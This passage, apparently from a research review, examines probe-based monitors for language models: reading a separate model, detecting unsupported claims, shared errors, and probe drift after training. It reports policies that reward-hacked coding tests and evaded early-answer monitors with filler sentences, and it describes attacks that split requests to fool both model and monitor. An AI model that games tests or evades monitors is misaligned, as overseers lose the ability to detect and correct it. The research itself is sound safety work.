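If 40% of attacks work on the acting model and the monitor catches 90% of those, then 4% of all attacks both work and go undetected. If the monitor instead catches 90% of all attacks, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how many of the undetected attacks work. A separate reader helps if it tends to catch the inputs that defeat the acting model.

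A second model may help somewhat, because an attacker often can't see its scores and evading a monitor can make the attack less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. When Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that detect database code, the model made more errors in the code it wrote.

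However, the same technique may achieve both goals. Presenting a request as fiction can make a model more willing to answer and make the exchange look less harmful to any reader. Once the acting model complies, the attacker can also ask it to disguise the harmful content, as with the renamed chemicals, without optimising an input against the second model.

No published experiment seems to have measured the benefit directly. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes internal probes as "harder to fool" than a model's final output, which, if true, would favour reading the acting model, but it gives no measurement. The closest evidence comes from about 7,000 exchanges that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues collected from red-teamers. Scores from a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 correlated less closely with those from a separate text classifier than scores from two separate classifiers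 did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The two monitors thus make partly different mistakes on existing attacks. But the red-teamers had not aimed these attacks at the combination, and a probe and a text classifier differ in more than the model they use.

The same team later tested such a combination against live attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system without a probe. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so this result doesn't show that adding the probe made attacks harder. The probe also screened what reached the separate classifier, so an attacker only had to mislead the probe, as in the two-stage designs described earlier.

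Even if a separate reader makes each attack less likely to succeed, it may only delay the first success. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of both working and escaping detection, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, the chance is still 39%. To measure how much a separate reader lowers the per-attempt rate, researchers would have to fit the same kind of probe on the acting model, a frozen copy and an unrelated model, and let attackers make the same number of attempts against each.

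## Reading a different model

When an operator runs the probe on an unrelated model, that model shares only the text with the acting model. It was trained separately, so it represents the text in its own way, and training the acting model cannot change those representations.

### What the two models no longer share

Unrelated models usually split text into tokens differently. A name that is one token in the acting model may be three in the other model, so the 40th token in one may not match the 40th in the other. This hardly matters if the monitor pools its scores over the whole response, but an operator who wants to know which word triggered the alert has to match the tokens by their position in the text. The layers don't correspond either, so a developer who has found the best layer in one model must search again in another.

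The reader also relies on what it learned in its own training. If the acting model writes that someone served in the army when they served in the navy, the reader can register the error only if it learned the correct fact. This can be an advantage when the acting model has learned something false, because its activations may represent the claim as true, while a reader that learned the truth could still represent it as false.

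A second model that reads only the acting model's text has no access to anything the acting model computed but didn't write. A second model can also process the acting model's activations directly and describe them in words, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026). That method needs a separately trained adapter for each model and layer, and it doesn't work with a closed model because it requires access to the acting model's activations.

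### Finding unsupported claims with an observer

Rathmayr and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a different model as reader. They use an observer to find claims that the source documents don't support. They fitted and tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six language models wrote from supplied documents when answering questions, summarising, or turning structured data into prose. Human annotators had marked every unsupported passage, and a response counts as positive if it contains at least one. They used 15,090 responses for fitting and 2,700 for testing, of which 35% were positive.

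After averaging the observer's middle-layer activations over the response tokens, the probe rescales each entry, keeps the 512 directions in which the training activations vary most, and applies logistic regression. The researchers repeated this with four observers:

| Observer | Layer read, counting back from the output | AUROC | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15 of 36 | 0.879 | 60 ms |
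| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 of 28 | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.888 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20 of 48 | 0.894 | 198 ms |

On an A100 GPU, the observer's forward pass takes nearly all of that time, and the probe takes less than half a millisecond.

Averaging over the response beat reading a single token by at least 0.07 in all 28 combinations of observer and layer that the researchers tried. They also had to stop the probe from memorising its training data. When the probe on the 14B observer used every entry of the activation and the default penalty on large weights, it reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses but 0.801 on the test responses. Keeping only 512 directions of the activation almost closed this gap, and a stronger penalty worked about as well.

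Among responses of similar length, the best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.881, so it isn't simply detecting long responses, which offer more room for error. Length alone gives 0.664. The probes' performance depends more on the kind of text. On HaluEval, a separate dataset, the four probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, but 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

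### One probe for six writers

Results for each writing model give a better idea of how one probe would serve several models. These are for the 14B observer:

| Model that wrote the responses | Responses with unsupported claims | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.842 |
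| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 |
| All responses together | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The combined figure is higher than the average because the models differ so much in how often they make unsupported claims. A detector that recognised only which model wrote a response, and ranked responses by that model's error rate, would get an AUROC of about 0.72 on the combined set but 0.5 on any one model's responses. An operator who monitors a single model should therefore expect an AUROC closer to the figures for individual models.

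The fairest available comparison with a method that reads the writer's own activations is on Llama-2-13B's responses, where the observer probe scored 0.916 and ReDeEP has a published score of 0.824. ReDeEP measures how much a model relies on the documents and how much on its own memory. The gap doesn't show that reading a different model works better, because the observer probe was trained on thousands of human-labelled responses, some of them by Llama-2-13B, and ReDeEP's score doesn't use those labels. Running the same probe on Llama-2-13B's own activations would show which model is better to read.

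Rathmayr and colleagues also compare their method with LUMINA. On responses from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, LUMINA has a published score of 0.857, and the observer probe averages 0.818. They class LUMINA among methods that read the model that wrote the response, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT are closed models whose activations outsiders can't obtain. If LUMINA's score does come from those models' responses, it must also have read a different model, so the comparison doesn't test reading the writing model against reading another one.

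The main practical argument for an outside reader is that one monitor can cover many acting models, including new ones. To test this, the researchers refitted the probe without one writer's responses, then tested it on them. With equal amounts of training data, average AUROC changed by no more than 0.004 for any observer. However, RAGTruth gives all six writers the same documents and questions, so the probe had still seen the test prompts with other models' responses. When the researchers removed those prompts as well, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.018 to a rise of 0.013. Covering a new writer therefore probably lowers AUROC by no more than about 0.02. All six writers date from 2023, so a current model could differ from them more than they differ from each other.

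For the same reason, the monitor can keep working without refitting after the acting model is updated, as long as the updated model's text remains similar enough to the text the probe was trained on. The alarm threshold transfers less well, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often a model makes unsupported claims. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of responses with unsupported claims and also flags 15% of the others. Then 84% of alarms are correct if half of a model's responses contain such claims, but only 37% are correct if 10% do. An operator who uses one probe for several models may therefore need a separate threshold for each.

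### Asking the same model in words

An operator could instead ask the second model whether the response contains anything unsupported. This also needs only the text, but the answer depends on the layers that turn activations into words. A probe reads activations directly from an earlier layer and learns from labelled examples how to interpret them.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared probing an observer with asking it directly. They asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, so both methods took one forward pass. Asking gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Probes on the same observers scored 0.166 to 0.470 higher, with the smallest gap for the 14B model.

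That gap reflects several differences. The probe learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the observer had only a question. The researchers wrote a single prompt and didn't adjust it for any model. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing with it, so a better prompt would probably narrow the gap. The observers also had to answer without first reasoning about the documents.

Other comparisons show smaller gaps, and sometimes none. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 models choose the better of two answers on eight benchmarks, then fitted probes on the same models' activations. The probes agreed with human preferences 12 percentage points more often than the models' own verdicts did. Many models favour an answer because of its position, and averaging the verdicts over both orders reduced the probes' lead to 7 points. On two of the eight benchmarks, the averaged verdicts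 did better than the probes. On two other tasks, where the model graded one answer at a time, reading the activations gave no advantage.

The largest gap was on a benchmark where the worse answer is deliberately more polished. Verdicts were right 46% of the time, while a probe was right 85% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 80% of the time, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features from the activations, the probe was right 69% of the time. It had therefore picked up more than length, but much less than its 85% accuracy suggested.

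Small models may gain the most from a probe when they read another model's output. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to grade reasoning written by Llama-3-8B. On most tasks, probes improved F1 by more than 20 points over prompting the same models. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. The labels came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, so the probes learned to reproduce its ratings, including any mistakes.

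The lead may shrink when a classifier is also trained on the output side. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a strong baseline built from output-side information raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on another. The baseline was already close to perfect on the first task, which left little room for improvement.

These results favour a probe when the reader is small and the operator has labelled examples of the exact problem. A written verdict needs no labels, and the model can add reasons that a person can check. The probe's advantage is much less certain when there is enough compute for a large second model that reasons before answering, because none of these comparisons tested a written verdict from such a model.

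### From unsupported claims to hidden intent

An outside reader is unusually well suited to detecting unsupported claims, because it only has to compare the response with the documents the operator has supplied. If a company's revenue is $3 million in a document and $5 million in the response, the claim is unsupported whether the acting model misread the number or invented it.

However, an outside reader may be unable to detect hidden intent. Suppose an agent deletes a log file and reports that it was freeing disk space. Its real reason, which could be to remove evidence, may be private information in the acting model, like the hidden preference in the earlier cloud-provider example. An outside reader must give identical transcripts the same score, whether or not the agent's report is true.

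An outside reader can still respond to signs of intent in the text. It could learn that agents often delete logs after unauthorised actions and raise its score whenever the two occur together. The separate reader in Countdown worked at least partly this way, since a policy that peeked had to name the forbidden file. But a model good at concealment would leave fewer such signs, and it could write an explanation that fits the rest of the transcript. Nobody asked the RAGTruth writers to hide their unsupported claims, so the AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 are little evidence of how well a reader would catch a model that is trying to avoid detection. They also don't cover an acting model that receives the reader's scores and learns which sentences lower them.

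### How large the reader needs to be

Operators will often want the reader to be smaller than the acting model, because the separate pass takes extra compute. A small reader may miss errors that it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to detect.

Model size made little difference to detecting unsupported claims in the RAGTruth tests, where going from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised AUROC by only 0.015. An earlier study suggests that the effect of size may depend on the type of error. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) also probed a separate model for unsupported text, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no prior work of this kind. On news summaries with an invented detail, a probe on Gemma-2-9B had an F1 of 0.98. On stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a bald character going for a haircut, its F1 was about 0.70,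 compared with 0.84 for Gemma-2-27B. Size may matter more for these contradictions because detecting them requires an inference, whereas noticing an unfamiliar detail requires little more than comparing words.

Further training can improve a reader without making it larger. After the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 more stories with correct endings and refitted the probe, its F1 on the contradictions was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the original model in a separate evaluation. This extra training needed no examples of contradictions. But language models wrote both the correct and the contradictory endings, so the reader may have become better at recognising their style as well as at following the story.

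Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of model size more systematically. They had 20 models process the same texts and fitted probes on each model's activations. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, such as one that gives the wrong branch of the armed forces for a person. Performance on this task depends on the facts the reading model has learned, because the text doesn't give the answer.

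They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error on the truth task fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. For this family, Qwen2.5, the results closely follow

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size therefore lowers the error by about 14%. In the four other families, a doubling lowered it by between 7% and 24%.

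Larger readers also need fewer labels. With D labels, the fitted error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3400 / (3400 + D√N)

which starts at 0.5, the error of a guess, and falls towards E(N). Take readers with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With unlimited labels, the formula gives errors of 0.095 and 0.059. With 1,000 labels, it gives 0.32 and 0.19, so the choice of reader matters much more when labels are scarce. The formula is only approximate, with a typical deviation from the measured errors of 0.03.

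Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, report a similar pattern for deception. Probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion. But each probe read responses written by the model it was probing, so the larger models may have been easier to monitor partly because they wrote different lies. Li and colleagues also found that the larger model in a family sometimes graded answers less accurately, with or without a probe.

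None of these experiments tests the case that most worries advocates of reading the acting model, in which a strong model deliberately hides something from a weaker reader. On RAGTruth, the observer's AUROC was lowest on GPT-4, which was probably the most capable of the six writers and may have made subtler errors. This is a slight hint that stronger writers are harder to monitor, but GPT-4 had only 42 responses with unsupported claims, too few to establish a trend.

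### Shared blind spots

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

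*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that this similarity affects written verdicts. When models graded each other's answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

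A probe might avoid this problem if two models represent a claim differently inside but arrive at the same wrong output. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by fitting truth probes on 15 models and giving each pair of models the same claims. If two readers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

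p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the share is 8.2%. In that case, if one model writes down the false claims it accepts and the other monitors it, the monitor misses 41% of those claims (8.2 out of 20), compared with 20% of all false claims.

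Probes did reduce shared mistakes. Pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written verdicts that accepted the same share of claims overall. But the improvement came from each probe being more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. Choosing models from different families helped less than one might hope:

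| Kind of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False claims both accept, same family | False claims both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both kinds of probe, but with logistic regression the share of false claims accepted by both probes in a pair rose slightly. Two of the five families each had only one model, a relatively inaccurate one that could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two families, the share for logistic regression was 8.4% in both same-family and mixed pairs.

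Individual pairs differed far more, with shared acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. An operator should measure the overlap between candidate models on claims like those the monitor will face, instead of relying on the names of their developers. Some of this overlap can be found without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give both readers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both readers accept both claims, they must share an error. This test misses cases where both readers consistently prefer the false claim, which are common with probes. On three of the four datasets tested, it found only 5 to 39% of the probes' shared errors.

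In these tests, neither model had written the claims. Gorbett's team expect errors to overlap more when one model monitors another's writing, because a model's own false statements tend to be the ones it finds plausible. A model that deliberately lies about something it represents correctly, however, hasn't made a mistake the reader could share, so a reader that also represents the fact correctly may catch the lie. But if the lie is about the acting model's own goals, the reader has no such fact to draw on.

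## Checking that a monitor still works after the acting model changes

When the acting model changes, a probe on it can stop working without warning, even if nobody trains against the probe. Duan fitted probes for harmful requests, personal data and other targets on two models, then applied them after routine updates, in 2,520 combinations of model, target, layer, update and random seed. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision caused a drop this large in 1 to 3%. Across all updates, the drop occurred in 57% of cases for personal data probes and 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse, so finding that one probe still works is little evidence that another does.

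### Where a concept can go

A concept that a probe used to detect can move to another direction in the same layer, disappear from the layer, or stay there in a form no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues observed all three outcomes in an image classifier. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs that always showed landbirds against land and waterbirds against water, and tried several ways to stop it from relying on the background.

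*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a training failure in which freshly fitted probes lose accuracy. This differs from drift that a simple map can undo. When the researchers penalised reliance on one fixed background direction, the model came to represent backgrounds along a different one. Another penalty targeted a direction that they kept updating, and the model could lower its loss by weakening its background signal. After that training, the AUROC of new probes had fallen from 0.98 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes did at most 0.02 better than linear ones, so the layer had lost part of the information.

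The researchers produced the nonlinear case with LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds. After they applied it at an intermediate layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98.

### Why a deleted concept comes back

Fel and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain why a concept moves. The network receives an input c that it may use and an input u that it should ignore. An encoder turns them into an activation h, in which u appears along a vector W_u, and a head computes the output ŷ = w·h. Training has already taught the network to use both inputs. The researchers then delete the part of every activation that lies along W_u, and training continues. If P stands for this deletion and δ = ŷ − y for the error, gradient descent changes W_u at the rate

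dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δu]

where Pw is the part of the head's weights that the deletion leaves in use, and E[δu] is the average of the error times u.

Suppose the target is y = c + 2u, where c and u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is (c, u) and w = (1, 2), so the output equals y. Deleting the second entry leaves an output of c and an error of −2u. E[δu] is then −2 and Pw is (1, 0), so W_u changes at the rate (2, 0). An update with step size 0.1 moves W_u from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). The first entry of the activation is now c + 0.2u, so the head's output depends on u again after one update. The second entry receives no gradient, so it is still u.

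The new signal for u lies along the direction that the head already uses for c, so deleting it also deletes part of c. Fel and colleagues saw this in a slightly larger, nonlinear network. When they updated the deleted direction at most once every 20 steps, a fresh deletion cut accuracy to about 0.50, although the network could have reached 0.65 without using u.

With updates every 10 steps or more often, the network instead encoded u nonlinearly. A linear probe for u reached an R² (the share of variation explained) of at most 0.014, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. Accuracy after a fresh deletion was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.81, so the network was still using u. These results come from one seed. In a separate experiment with five seeds and an update every 20 steps, the network first rebuilt a linear signal, then switched to a nonlinear one after about 600 steps. How often a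 developer can safely refit therefore also depends on how long training lasts.

### Information in a covariance

A layer can encode a concept that no linear probe can reliably detect. For example, let c and u independently be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be (c, c × u). The concept is present when u is 1.

- With the concept, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1).
- Without it, the activation is (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

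Both groups have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each entry. They differ only in the covariance between the entries, which is 1 with the concept and −1 without it. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives scores of b ± (w₁ + w₂) when the concept is present and b ± (w₁ − w₂) when it is absent. Both pairs of scores are symmetric around b, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. The product of the two entries, however, is always 1 with the concept and −1 without it.

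The model's later layers can also recover the concept. For example, |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| is 2 with the concept and −2 without it, and a layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, can compute this difference. In the bird classifier, linear probes could read the background again within two layers of the LEACE operation. A final linear head can't use the concept in its hidden form, so whether the concept still affects behaviour depends on the later layers.

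### Five levels of monitoring

The five levels of checks from Fel and colleagues, introduced earlier, help distinguish these outcomes. The last column of the table lists what a failure at each level would mean.

| Level | What the tester uses | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | The monitor in use no longer works, but the layer may still contain the concept |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | Refitting a linear probe won't repair the monitor at this layer |
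| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer | The layer has probably lost the concept, or holds it in a form too complex for this probe |
| 4 | A new probe on another layer | The layers tested probably don't contain it in a readable form |
| 5 | A different model that reads the text | The text doesn't reveal the behaviour to that model |

A failure at levels 2 to 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new probe may have failed only because it had too little training data. Running the original probe on a frozen copy falls outside this ordering, because it changes only the model the monitor reads.

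The long harmlessness runs show how to use the levels. After 400 updates with an attached score, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.70, but an operator would have needed labelled examples to know to reverse them. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control run without a harm penalty. The concept had therefore mostly moved to other directions, where a refitted linear probe could detect it.

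The original probes on other layers would have been a poor backup, since they lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The gradient passes through every layer below the probe it targets, so it changes those layers too. The result comes from one seed, and the 0.30 figure covers only tokens whose activation vectors were shorter than the cutoff the researchers used to exclude them from training.

The method refitted its probe after every update. This led to a nonlinear signal in the small network, but none appeared in the harmlessness runs. One likely reason is that the small network could always lower its loss by using u, whereas nothing in the harmlessness runs rewarded harmful content. A policy that gets more reward by cheating is more like the small network, so an operator shouldn't assume a linear refit will always be enough.

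### Rotation without failure

Measuring how far a concept's direction has turned can be a misleading way to check a monitor. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral against a frozen copy, the difference between its average harmful and harmless activations turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84.

For example, suppose the probe has w = (1, 0) and the difference between the two averages starts at (2, 0). Training then changes the difference to (2, 2.4), which rotates its direction by about 50 degrees. The average scores are still 2 apart, because the probe gives the second entry zero weight. If the scores within each group are spread out the same way as before, the AUROC doesn't change.

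Ordinary model development can also rotate the direction a probe reads without making the probe much less accurate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later models built from each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe requests, compared with the 82 to 86% expected from the rotation alone. This was partly because the direction had rotated towards directions in which the requests hardly vary. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy.

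A monitor can also fail when activations shift without rotating, as happened in the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

### Thresholds can fail when rankings do not

Checking only AUROC will miss a shift in all the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with publicly released model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it after the update. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

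The operator can reset the monitor's threshold without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. This works only if the stored prompts are in fact harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold restores only the false-positive rate, and measuring recall still requires labelled harmful examples.

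### Comparing two readers

A frozen copy gives an operator a further check that needs no labels, even if the everyday monitor reads the acting model:

1. Before training, save a copy of the model, the original probe, and a set of harmless and harmful texts.
2. After training, run the saved texts through both models and apply the original probe to each model's activations.
3. Do the same with responses that the trained model has recently written.
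4. Compare the two scores for each text, both directly and as a rank among that reader's scores for the saved harmless texts.

As in the earlier worked example, any gap between the two readers' scores must come from the change in weights. The interpretations below are inferences from the training experiments, and no study has validated them as a diagnostic test.

| Acting model's score | Frozen copy's score | Likely explanation |
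|---|---|---|
| High | High | The behaviour is present, or both readers give a false alarm |
| Low | High | Training changed the activations, so the monitor on the acting model may be failing |
| High | Low | The activations drifted upwards, or the acting model represents something that the copy can't learn from the text |
| Low | Low | The behaviour is absent, or the text expresses it in a form that the probe misses |

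The saved texts show how much the scores have drifted in general, and the recent responses show whether the trained model treats its own writing differently. Suppose the acting model's scores are 0.3 lower than the copy's on saved texts but 1.8 lower on recent responses. General drift could explain 0.3 of the 1.8 gap, and the other 1.5 is specific to what the model now writes. Testing only on saved texts would miss that 1.5, which is the kind of shift Wong and colleagues found in policies that had learned to cheat.

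If the scores differ but the ranks don't, resetting the threshold may be enough. If harmful texts have also dropped in rank, the probe needs refitting or another repair. The operator can run the check on a sample of responses after each update, which takes far less compute than running the copy on every response.

The result is hardest to interpret when both readers give low scores. In Gupta and Jenner's evasion experiment, changes in the text caused about 70% of the fall in detection, and most of those cases would have scored low on both readers. If the frozen copy also supplied the reward, training has pushed directly towards this result.

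### When a score near zero means nothing

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (October 2026) shows that a low monitor score can accompany different behaviours. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write short programs and was rewarded for passing a test included in each prompt. The model could therefore cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected. Hidden tests showed when it had done so.

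Three monitors each supplied a penalty in three runs of 120 updates, with only the random seed differing between runs of the same monitor. The first was a linear probe. The other two measured how early in its reasoning the policy settled on an answer, since a policy that cheats can write down the expected value at once. They cut the reasoning short, made the policy answer immediately, and counted how often this gave the same program as the full reasoning. One of these two used five cut-off points, and the other used one, a quarter of the way through. On responses from an earlier run without a monitor, the three monitors had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78.

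All six runs with an early-answer penalty ended with a median score of zero, but the share of responses that cheated was 9 to 16% in three runs and 88 to 94% in the other three. In the runs with more cheating, the policy had learned to open with generic sentences about planning or reading the tests. It still gave the same kind of answer, but only after the cut-off.

The researchers had validated the probe at the position where the program ends, but during training it read a later position, after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. At that later position the score was close to zero whatever the policy did, and it was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded update. The policy ended up cheating in 95 to 97% of responses in all three runs without having learned to evade the probe.

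The researchers also compared two readers, the trained policy and a reference model. They applied the probe at its proper position to each model's activations on each run's final responses. The reference model came from the run without a monitor, which had also supplied the probe's training data, so it was a fixed reader but not a copy of the policy's starting point.

| Monitor in training | Responses that cheat | Average score, trained policy | Average score, reference model |
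|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probe | 95% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Probe | 97% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Probe | 96% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Five cut-offs | 16% | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Five cut-offs | 94% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Five cut-offs | 88% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| One cut-off | 93% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| One cut-off | 13% | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| One cut-off | 9% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that neither reader's averages identify the runs with little cheating. That is clearly right when the trained policies are the readers, since a run with 88% cheating scored lower than one with 16%. When the reference model is the reader, though, all seven runs with heavy cheating scored at least 0.32 and the other three at most 0.25. This is encouraging for fixed readers, but there were only ten runs, the gap is small, and nobody had chosen a threshold in advance.

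The six runs with ambiguous scores used monitors that measure the policy's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about activation monitors. The probe runs show a more basic problem, which an operator can test for by giving the monitor known good and bad examples before and during training, in exactly the format and position that it will read. If the good and bad examples don't score differently, a low score on a new response is meaningless. Even when the scores differ, a low score still needs support from a direct test of behaviour, such as the hidden tests in this experiment.

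### What a repair needs

Refitting a probe takes hundreds of labelled examples. Duan used up to 1,000 per target, including those held out for testing, and Tsatsos used 450 requests. In 42 cases that Duan examined, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

A developer can often reuse the old texts and labels. To follow sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in when a user wrongly objects) through training, Fel and colleagues ran the same 4,706 conversations through each new version of a model and kept the original labels. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 in their separate test, while new linear probes stayed at 1.0. Reusing labels works when they describe the text, such as whether an answer contains instructions for a weapon, but can fail when they describe the model. In the earlier cloud-provider example, training turns a true denial into a lie, so a new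 probe trained with the old label would learn to treat the lie as honest. The developer also needs newly labelled responses from the trained model to test whether the probe recognises a new form of the behaviour.

A developer who has kept the original model can try to repair the probe without labels by running any set of texts through both versions and fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. The original probe then reads the mapped activations. Duan examined 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. This method repaired all 111, where repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or raising it above 0.70. But a linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so the method can't work if the new model no longer represents the concept linearly at that layer. Shire and Kim found that one common way of fitting the map left the false-positive rate wrong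 by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested, so an operator would need to reset the threshold as well.

Other methods aim to make probes easier to transfer. Alpman and Altun moved probes between models using unlabelled text and found that simple probes based on the difference of means transferred best. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes withstand model updates better than standard probes do if they describe each activation by its similarity to the activations from a set of reference texts. Both methods could reduce how often a probe needs refitting, but the operator would still need labelled examples to check whether the probe worked on the new model.
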